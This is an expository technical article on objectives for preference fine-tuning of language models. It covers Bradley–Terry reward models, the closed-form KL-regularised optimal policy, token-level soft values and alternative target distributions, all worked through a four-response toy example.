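# Discriminative and generative objectives for fine-tuning language models on preferences, and how they relate to KL-regularised reward maximisation

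## Language models, preference data and the two kinds of objective

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already continue text and follow instructions, and it now learns from human judgements about which of two answers is better. The training needs an objective, a function of the model's parameters that an optimiser maximises or minimises. Researchers have proposed many, and most are either discriminative or generative. A discriminative objective trains the model to predict which response people prefer, or whether a response is good or bad. A generative objective fits a probability distribution over the responses themselves, usually by maximum likelihood. One can derive some objectives of each kind from the same problem, that of maximising reward while keeping the model close to the one that fine-tuning started with.

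### A model as a distribution over whole responses

A language model takes a prompt $x$ and writes a response $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the probability of a complete response as the product of these steps:

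$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

For each prompt, the model defines one distribution over all complete responses, even though it works token by token. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and the preference literature uses the same term. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts.

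A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so we use a toy prompt with four responses to show the arithmetic. The reward is a number that measures how good a response is.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 |

The reference model gives the worst response most often and the best one least often. Its average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0.

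The simplest way to improve the policy is supervised fine-tuning. Someone collects good responses to many prompts, and the optimiser minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over them. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which makes the collected responses as probable as possible under the model. The loss on a demonstration of D is $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$ at the start and falls as D becomes more probable. If the demonstrators give D seven times in ten and C the other three, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough model the policy learns to give them in the same proportions. The rewards in the table affect the policy only through any influence they had on the demonstrators' choices.

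Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, object that training on right answers raises their probability without necessarily making wrong answers improbable. Their example is the question of which is bigger, 9.11 or 9.9, where the right and wrong answers differ only in the last token. The objection applies to training that stops early, since a model that gave the right last token all the probability would have none left for the wrong one. But if training raises the right token's probability from 30% to 50%, the extra 20 points may all come from tokens other than the wrong one, and the likelihood is the same as if they had come from the wrong one.

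### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

Preference data include the wrong answer explicitly, since each record is a triplet $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a prompt, the preferred response and the dispreferred one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response is a draft of a polite apology with a new deadline, and the dispreferred one is advice to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to score them on a consistent scale.

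To get from comparisons to rewards, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. In the toy example, D's reward is 3 higher than A's, so an annotator prefers D in 95.3% of comparisons. A gap of 1 gives 73.1%, and equal rewards give an even split. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to older work on how people choose among discrete options. It follows exactly if an annotator perceives each reward with independent standard Gumbel noise added and picks the larger sum.

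The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to all four toy rewards changes no preference, and comparisons can never reveal the rewards' absolute level. The formula can also be wrong. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30, no rewards reproduce their choices, because the three reward gaps would all have to be positive and also sum to zero. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting the formula to such data still yields the closest Bradley–Terry model, with closeness averaged over the pairs that the dataset compares, so pairs that annotators saw often count for more.

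A reward model is a network trained to compute $r(x,y)$. In the standard design, a language model processes the prompt and response, and an added linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Lambert (2025) describes this design and provides code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$ over the triplets, commonly in one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

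Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages in Lambert's outline. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well.

The last step needs a brake. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a policy that pursues it hard enough will find responses that score well and are bad. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference model, which gives KL-regularised reward maximisation:

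$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. The toy example uses $\beta = 1$ unless stated otherwise. At that value, a policy that always answers D gets a reward of 3 minus a penalty of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$, for a net 0.70. The reference model does better, with a reward of 1.0 and no penalty. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy that always answers D does better, with a net 1.85 against 1.0. Neither policy is optimal at either setting. The next section derives the exact solution.

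### KL divergence in two directions

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over the first distribution only, and much of the comparison between objectives depends on this asymmetry.

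Let $\pi^*$ be the target distribution, which training on an objective would reach with unlimited data and model capacity. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, is averaged over the target. It is large when the policy gives little probability to something the target produces often, so it penalises omissions. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, is averaged over the policy. It penalises the policy for producing things that the target almost never produces, but omitting half of what the target produces increases it comparatively little.

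A numerical example illustrates the difference. Its target, used only here, puts 0.49 on each of A and D and 0.01 on each of B and C. The two policies to compare are a spread-out one, with 0.25 on each of the four, and a concentrated one, with 0.97 on D and 0.01 on each of the others.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Concentrated on D | 1.57 | 0.62 |

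The spread-out policy fits much better under the forward KL because it covers both A and D. The concentrated policy fits better under the reverse KL because it rarely produces B or C, and giving almost no probability to A barely matters.

Maximum likelihood training minimises the forward KL divergence, from the data's distribution to the model's, because the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over a dataset differs from that divergence only by a term that does not depend on $\theta$. The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL, which averages over the policy. Authors use these names inconsistently, and Zeng and colleagues call the RLHF penalty a forward KL, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first than to rely on the name.

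The direction also determines where an objective's training responses should come from. The sampling policy $\mu$ is the model that generated them. Lambert points out that "on-policy" has a strict meaning in reinforcement learning, where the data must come from the current policy, and a looser one in preference tuning, where writers often include responses from the checkpoint at which preference training began. Because large training runs generate responses in batches, a practical definition between these two counts data as on-policy if they come from the current policy or a version of it a few updates old. Off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as human writers, another model or a much earlier checkpoint. An average over the policy requires on-policy samples. An average over the target is harder to estimate because usually nobody can sample from the target, so responses from another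 source must be weighted to correct for where they came from.

### Discriminative and generative learning

The terms "discriminative" and "generative" are older than language models. In classification, a discriminative method models only the probability of the label given the input, $p(\text{label}\mid\text{input})$. A generative method models the joint probability of inputs and labels, $p(\text{input},\text{label})$, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. The generative method seems wasteful because it solves a larger problem than classification requires, and by 2001 most researchers thought discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable.

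*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. Both draw a linear boundary and differ only in the criterion used to fit them. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes because it converges to the best linear boundary. But it may need a number of examples proportional to $n$, the number of input features, while naive Bayes can get close to its own final error, which is usually higher, with a number proportional to $\log n$.

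The gap comes from how each method uses the data. Naive Bayes counts how often each feature occurs in each class, treating each feature separately, and the number of examples needed for all the counts to be accurate grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Logistic regression has to fit all its weights jointly. The logarithmic rate for naive Bayes depends on some conditions, chiefly that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class. On 15 standard datasets, Ng and Jordan mostly saw the pattern they predicted: naive Bayes did better with little data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the data grew. In a few cases, mainly on the smallest datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

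Later work has extended the result and also challenged it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, proved the same two rates for more than two classes and for the logistic loss used in practice (the 2001 analysis had assumed direct minimisation of the error count). Xue and Titterington, in a 2008 *Comment* on the original paper, disputed that there are two distinct regimes. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on nine text classification datasets. With 12 layers, generative classifiers did better when data were scarce, as the 2001 result would suggest. With one layer this pattern disappeared, and only the discriminative model kept improving as data grew. With 12 layers and plenty of data, the best model was a masked language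 model, which fills in blanked-out words and which Kasa and colleagues count as nearly generative.

These results don't justify predicting that generative objectives will need less preference data, because the logarithmic rate is specific to naive Bayes and a preference-tuned model starts from extensive pretraining. But the idea of fitting one family of models by two criteria still applies, and so does the warning that the better criterion with unlimited data can be the worse choice for a limited dataset.

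### Three uses of the same two words

In writing on preferences, "discriminative" and "generative" have at least three meanings, one of which is not relevant here. A "generative reward model" is a language model that judges responses by writing text. Some write a critique. Others give a verdict. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model reads two responses, and a response's score is the log-probability the model gives to the token naming it as better. *RRC* (2026) reports that such models rank responses much better than ordinary scalar reward models trained on the same preferences, but bring only marginal gains when their scores are used for reinforcement learning. Generative reward models supply rewards, which a developer can use in either kind of policy objective.

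A second meaning, the closest to Ng and Jordan's, concerns what is modelled in the preference data. Pukdee and colleagues compare the two options. The generative one fits a distribution over triplets, $P(x,y^+,y^-)$, and recovers preferences by Bayes' rule. If the fitted model gives probability 0.019 to the triplet in which D beats A and 0.001 to the reverse, the implied preference for D is 0.019/0.020, or 95%. The discriminative option is the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes the prompt and both responses as given and models only which response won. Both recover the true preferences when their assumptions hold, but the generative model must also learn which prompts and responses appear in the data.

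The third meaning, and the one that matters most for choosing an objective, is about how the policy itself learns: by likelihood, as in supervised fine-tuning, or by contrast between better and worse responses. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known contrastive method, applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy without a separate reward model. Guo and colleagues build their contrast differently. They give each response a score $s_\theta$ and maximise the share of the good response among all possible texts:

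$$P_d(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s_\theta(y,x)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(s_\theta(y',x)/\tau\big)}$$

One of the two choices for the score is the policy's own log-probability. With that choice and the temperature $\tau$ set to 1, the denominator is the sum of all the response probabilities, which is 1, so the objective is supervised fine-tuning again. It differs only when $\tau$ is not 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ every probability is squared, so under the toy reference model A contributes 0.16 of the denominator's 0.30, and training on D pushes hardest against A. Changing $\tau$ also changes the policy that training aims for. If demonstrators give D 70% of the time and C 30%, the policy trained at $\tau = 0.5$ would give D about 60% of the time and C about 40%.

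## Deriving the distribution that maximises reward under a KL penalty

In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, the reference model scores 1.0 on the KL-regularised objective and a policy that always answers D scores 0.70. The best possible score is 1.548, and exactly one policy reaches it. To get that policy, multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale the results to add to one:

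$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The rescaling constant $Z$ is the partition function. It differs from prompt to prompt, but it does not depend on the policy.

### Rewriting the objective as a divergence

Fix one prompt and let $\pi$ be any distribution over responses. The KL penalty is an average over $\pi$, as the expected reward is, so the two fit into one expectation. With the arguments $x$ and $y$ left out for brevity, it is

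$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Next, take $-\beta$ outside and move the reward into the logarithm, using $r/\beta=\log\exp(r/\beta)$. This gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp(r/\beta)}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator is not a probability distribution. In the toy example it adds to 4.702. But the denominator equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$, by the definition of $\pi^*$, and $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average:

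$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

Lambert goes through the same algebra in smaller steps in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves the identity for any scoring signal, such as a win rate in place of a reward. The only substantive condition is that $Z$ be finite, which a bounded reward guarantees.

Only the last term depends on the policy. That the divergence is positive unless the two distributions agree is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from $\log t\le t-1$, where equality holds only at $t=1$:

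$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}-1\Big]\le 0$$

So no policy scores above $\beta\log Z$, and any policy that scores exactly $\beta\log Z$ must be $\pi^*$. That settles optimality and uniqueness together, without calculus. (It concerns distributions. Gradient descent on a network's parameters can still get stuck.)

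The identity also gives how far every other policy scores below the optimum. The policy that always answers D has a divergence from $\pi^*$ of $-\log 0.427=0.851$, so it scores $1.548-0.851=0.697$, which agrees with the 0.70 found directly. The reference model has a divergence of 0.548 and scores 1.0.

The identity holds for every policy, so even if a given network can't represent $\pi^*$, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$. Maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as fitting the policy to $\pi^*$ by reverse KL. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence to build a training loss in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. Every sensible divergence is minimised by $\pi^*$ if the network can represent it, but Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language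 Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that otherwise the best model can depend strongly on which divergence the training minimises.

The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference model, which is easy to confuse with its divergence from $\pi^*$, the measure of fit. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the same distinction, but its shorthand, that $J$ is proportional to the negative divergence from the target, omits the constant $\beta\log Z$. The constant has no effect on training, but it matters when comparing values of $J$ across prompts or settings of $\beta$.

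The target stays fixed during training because it depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. This is less obvious in the usual reinforcement learning presentation, which includes the penalty in a modified reward $r-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that changes whenever the policy does. The target does move if the developer replaces the reference model during training. Zhang, for instance, measures the penalty from whichever checkpoint generated the data. If each round starts from the result of the last and is solved exactly, two rounds at $\beta=1$ multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r}$ twice, which gives the target for $\beta=0.5$, and ten rounds give the target for $\beta=0.1$. Keeping $\beta$ constant in each round therefore sets no fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model over many rounds.

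### The Lagrange-multiplier route

Many texts derive the target by calculus instead. Treat the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ as free variables, attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint that they add to one, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero. Rearranged, the condition for each response is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}=r-\beta-\lambda$$

Solving gives $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)\exp(-1-\lambda/\beta)$. The last factor is the same for every response, and the constraint makes it equal $1/Z$. This stationary point is the unique maximum because $J$ is strictly concave, since expected reward is linear in the probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex.

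*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) maximises reward while keeping the KL divergence from the base model below a bound $\epsilon$, and derives a closed-form solution in which $\beta$ governs the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Here $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint. In the toy example, a bound of 0.536 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural) corresponds to $\beta=1$, and a bound of 1.399 nats to $\beta=0.5$. Above 2.303 nats the bound has no effect, since a policy that always answers D already satisfies it.

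Some developers choose a target KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ to reach it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training, aiming for 10 nats for writing positive text and 6 nats for writing vivid description.

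### The toy example and the two limits of beta

The calculation for $\beta=1$ takes one line per response.

| Response | Reference probability | $\exp(r)$ | Product | Target $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D | 0.1 | 20.086 | 2.009 | 0.427 |

The products add to $Z=4.702$. Expected reward rises from 1.0 to 2.084, with a KL of 0.536 from the reference model. Expected reward minus the KL is 1.548, which equals $\log Z$. The worst response still has a probability of 8.5%, because removing it entirely would increase the KL by more than it would increase expected reward.

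For any two responses, the target distribution multiplies the reference odds by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The odds of D against A rise from 1:4 under the reference model to 5:1 under the target. $Z$ cancels in these ratios, so pairs can be classified without computing it.

Adding a constant to every reward changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$, so it doesn't matter that comparisons can't determine the rewards' absolute level. The rewards' scale does matter, because doubling all rewards has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ from one project is therefore of little use in another unless the reward models have similar scales. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

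| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.360 | 0.298 | 0.220 | 0.122 | 1.103 | 0.005 | 1.051 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.084 | 0.536 | 1.548 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.693 | 1.399 | 1.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.302 | 2.770 |

As $\beta$ grows, $\exp(r/\beta)$ approaches 1 for every response, so the target approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. If C and D tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability in their reference proportions, two to one. At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty, so any split between tied responses is equally good and the solution is no longer unique.

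Korbak and colleagues use the term "distribution collapse" for what happens without a KL penalty. They argue that it is a flaw in the reward objective itself, because even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the best policy would write the single top-scoring text every time.

### Why the formula does not produce text

With four responses, $Z$ is a sum of four terms. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $10^{113}$ different texts. Computing $Z$ exactly would require the reward for each of them.

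$Z$ can be estimated by averaging $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses sampled from the reference model. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a handful of samples per prompt. Accurate estimates are difficult because rare, high-reward responses contribute a large part of the average. In the toy example, D has a probability of 10% under the reference model but accounts for 43% of $Z$. Ten samples miss D 35% of the time, and the estimate then averages 2.99, while the true value is 4.70. Smaller values of $\beta$ make this worse, and at $\beta=0.5$, D accounts for 75% of $Z$.

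Even knowing $Z$ exactly would not be enough to generate text. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) distinguishes two ways to define a distribution over text. An autoregressive model normalises its probabilities at each token, so the probabilities of complete texts automatically sum to one. An energy-based model gives each complete text a non-negative score and has to normalise over all texts at once. The reference model is autoregressive, but multiplying its probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ yields an energy-based model, which, as Go and colleagues put it, can score samples but not directly produce them. A reward defined only for finished responses does not directly indicate what the first token should be.

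One way around this is to draw many responses from the reference model and reweight them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Ziegler and colleagues did so in an experiment where the reward was a known sentiment classifier, to estimate the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. Their trained policies still fell well short of that estimate after 2 million continuations, but longer training largely closed the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate required too many samples to be practical. When the KL divergence is 10 nats, for example, a response drawn from $\pi^*$ is typically around $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model, so reference samples rarely include anything like it. Training a network to approximate $\pi^*$ moves most of this computation to the training stage, after which generating text takes only the usual amount of compute.

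### The target one token at a time

The target does have exact next-token probabilities, though computing them is another matter. Let $s$ be a prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let $M(s)$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ when the reference model finishes the response from there:

$$M(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

Adding up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix gives the prefix's reference probability times $M(s)/Z$. Dividing this quantity for the prefix plus one more token $a$ by the same quantity for the prefix alone gives

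$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{M(s,a)}{M(s)}$$

Each next-token probability is therefore reweighted by $M$, the expected exponentiated reward over possible continuations. Before the first token, $M$ equals $Z$, and after the last it equals $\exp(r/\beta)$. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response cancels the intermediate values of $M$ and gives the original formula.

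Reinforcement learning texts usually write the same thing in logarithms. The quantity $V(s)=\beta\log M(s)$ is called a soft value, and it obeys a recursion over the vocabulary:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp\big(V(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

For a finished response, $V$ is the reward. The per-token policy in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) has this form, with the reference probability multiplied by an exponentiated value and normalised over the next token only. However, $M(s)$ still averages over every possible completion, so it is about as hard to compute as $Z$ except near the end of a response.

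Averaging the exponentiated reward can rank tokens differently from averaging the reward. Suppose that each toy response has two tokens, that A and D begin with the token $u$, and that B and C begin with $v$. The reference model picks $u$ or $v$ with equal probability. Its average reward is much higher after $v$ (1.4) than after $u$ (0.6). But $M(u)=4.817$ and $M(v)=4.587$, so the target gives $u$ a slightly higher probability, 0.512, because D is reachable only through $u$. After $u$, the target gives D probability 0.834, so D's overall probability is $0.512 \times 0.834 = 0.427$, as found earlier.

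Tilting each token by the average future reward instead would give $u$ a probability of only 0.310. The four responses would then have probabilities 0.051, 0.245, 0.445 and 0.259, with C ahead of D. Some methods use such averages. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines value as the expected reward when the base model finishes the response, and notes that its token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one behind RLHF. Zhang gives the exact condition for token targets built from average rewards to multiply to the response-level target: the local normalising constants, accumulated along a response, must be the same for every response. The example does not meet this condition. Implementers of a token-level method should therefore check which kind of value it uses.

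The derivation also assumes that the model writes every token. A tool's output or a user's reply breaks this assumption if it is random, because tilting the probability of the whole exchange would also tilt the tool's and the user's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that the resulting policy takes excessive risks. If a tool call leads to a reward of 3 or 0 with equal chance, its expected reward is 1.5, but the exponentiated average at $\beta=1$ is 2.36. Taking an ordinary expectation of $V$ over whatever the model does not control, and keeping the exponentiated average for its own tokens, corrects this. Mu and colleagues, who train on multi-turn exchanges, avoid the problem by making the user's feedback a fixed message.

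### From KL control to language models

The mathematics is older than language models. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls the identities standard and cites work by Donsker and Varadhan from 1975. In control theory, Todorov, Kappen and others studied KL control, in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces inference over exponentiated rewards to a 2009 paper by Todorov. Levine brought several such lines of work together as control as inference, in which $\exp(r)$ represents the probability that an action was optimal and passing messages backwards through time gives the soft values. With a uniform prior, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for keeping the policy random.

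Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained recurrent networks to write melodies and molecules encoded as strings, and kept a frozen copy of each pretrained network as the prior. In two of the three variants they compared, a second network learned token-level soft values using a version of the recursion above. Listeners rated the tuned model's melodies significantly more pleasing than the original model's, and a higher percentage of the molecules were valid after tuning.

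Ziegler and colleagues applied the same penalty to a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, using a reward learned from human comparisons. They used it to keep the outputs varied and to stop the policy from leaving the region where the reward model is reliable. In the style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because annotators judged only style. They wrote down the closed-form target but used it only to estimate how well a policy could do.

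Korbak and colleagues focused on the target distribution, which they interpreted as a Bayesian update of the reference model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) later treats RLHF as one case of a more general procedure, in which the developer chooses a target distribution and then how to approximate it.

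## Choosing a different target: conditioning, win rates and preference-defined models

The exponential tilt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, depends on how we turn human judgements into a score for each response and how we penalise distance from the reference model. Other choices give other targets. The table applies the main alternatives to the toy example. Dividing each formula by its sum over the four responses gives probabilities.

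| Target | Formula before normalising | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, $\beta=1$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| Conditioned on a logistic verdict | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\sigma(r)$ | 0.290 | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.138 |
| Conditioned on success (C and D correct) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if correct, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Win rate $w$, $\tau=1$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(w/\tau)$ | 0.325 | 0.297 | 0.240 | 0.138 |
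| Defined by preferences, $\gamma=1$ | $\exp(r/\gamma)$ | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| Forward-KL penalty, $\beta=1$ | $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$ | 0.126 | 0.138 | 0.170 | 0.566 |

### Conditioning on a good response

One can treat the reference model as a prior over responses and "this response is good" as evidence. Writing $G=1$ for a good response, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(G=1\mid x,y)}{P(G=1\mid x)}$$

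A simple way to sample from this posterior is to draw responses from the reference model and keep each with the probability that it is good, but this is slow because many are discarded. *BRAIN* (Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to imitate the posterior, so that no samples need to be discarded at generation time.

The posterior equals the exponential tilt when $P(G=1\mid x,y)$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the toy example, if D is certainly good, then C must be good with probability 0.368, B with 0.135 and A with 0.050. The reference model produces a good response 23.4% of the time, and 43% of its good responses are D, the same share as under the tilt.

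Pandey and colleagues prove the equality for Bradley–Terry preferences under the extra assumption that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ with probability $P(G=1\mid y)/\bigl(P(G=1\mid y)+P(G=1\mid y')\bigr)$. An annotator would produce these preferences by picking one of the two responses at random, choosing it if it seems good, and otherwise starting again. If the annotator instead judges both responses every time and reports a preference only when exactly one seems good, the preferences still follow Bradley–Terry, but the reward is the log-odds of a good verdict, so $P(G=1\mid x,y)=\sigma(r)$. The posterior is then the much weaker target in the second row of the table.

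Both annotators would produce the same comparison data, so that data can't determine which posterior is right. The logistic version also depends on the rewards' absolute level. Subtracting 10 from all four toy rewards makes it nearly coincide with the exponential tilt, because $\sigma(t)\approx e^{t}$ when $t$ is very negative. A developer who wants to condition on a real "good" verdict therefore needs some labels on single responses.

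### The argument over Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues justify the KL penalty by the equivalence with Bayes' rule. On this view, reinforcement learning is only one way to approximate the posterior, and they think it fails as a definition of the goal because of distribution collapse. They also point out that methods which fit a similar target by minimising forward KL keep text varied without being reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the penalised objective works because it matches a distribution.

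The main reply is that a near-deterministic policy is often desirable. Choosing the best action requires no randomness, and someone who will read only one answer wants the one that looks best. In the toy example, always answering D gets a reward of 3.0, while sampling from the posterior gets 2.08 on average. If a user wants ten different answers, the reward can measure variety directly, for instance by scoring each attempt on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. Resemblance to web text is a crude substitute for measuring variety. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and stops it from changing faster than developers can update the reward model.

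Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. Suppose the reward model overrates D, whose true value is 0. A policy that always answers D then gets a true value of 0, while the posterior gets 0.80 and the reference model 0.70. People who doubt that feedback on hard questions will ever be reliable have a lasting reason to stay close to the reference model. So do people who want a predictor of text, since a conditional of the original distribution is what they are trying to build.

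The Bayesian reading explains the form of the target but doesn't determine $\beta$, so a developer still has to decide how sharp the target should be. Conditioning on two independent "good" verdicts squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and further verdicts sharpen the target more.

### Conditioning on success

For mathematics and programming, a verifier can often mark a response right or wrong, so the reward is 1 or 0. Conditioning on success then means removing the wrong responses and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If C and D are the correct toy answers, the target gives them probabilities 0.667 and 0.333, which keeps the reference model's two-to-one ratio. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) takes this distribution as the ideal for reasoning tasks. Of all the distributions that are always right, it has the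 smallest KL divergence from the reference model, here $-\log 0.3=1.20$ nats. Its normalising constant is the reference model's success rate, which one can estimate by counting correct samples.

The exponential tilt converges to this target as $\beta$ goes to zero, but the KL-regularised objective then does little to enforce the ratio between correct answers. At $\beta=0.01$, the success-conditioned target scores 0.988, and a policy that always answers C and never D scores 0.984. Kruszewski and colleagues say this weak enforcement reduces the variety of outputs from models trained by reinforcement learning. They keep the target but train the model to match it using divergences between forward and reverse KL. Of the methods they compared on theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, divergences near the forward KL gave the highest chance of solving a problem within 256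 attempts.

A different option is to condition the current policy on success in place of the reference model. Let $\rho_\theta$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt and $\pi_\theta^+$ the policy restricted to its correct responses. Every correct response is $1/\rho_\theta$ times as probable under $\pi_\theta^+$ as under $\pi_\theta$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^+\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\log\rho_\theta$$

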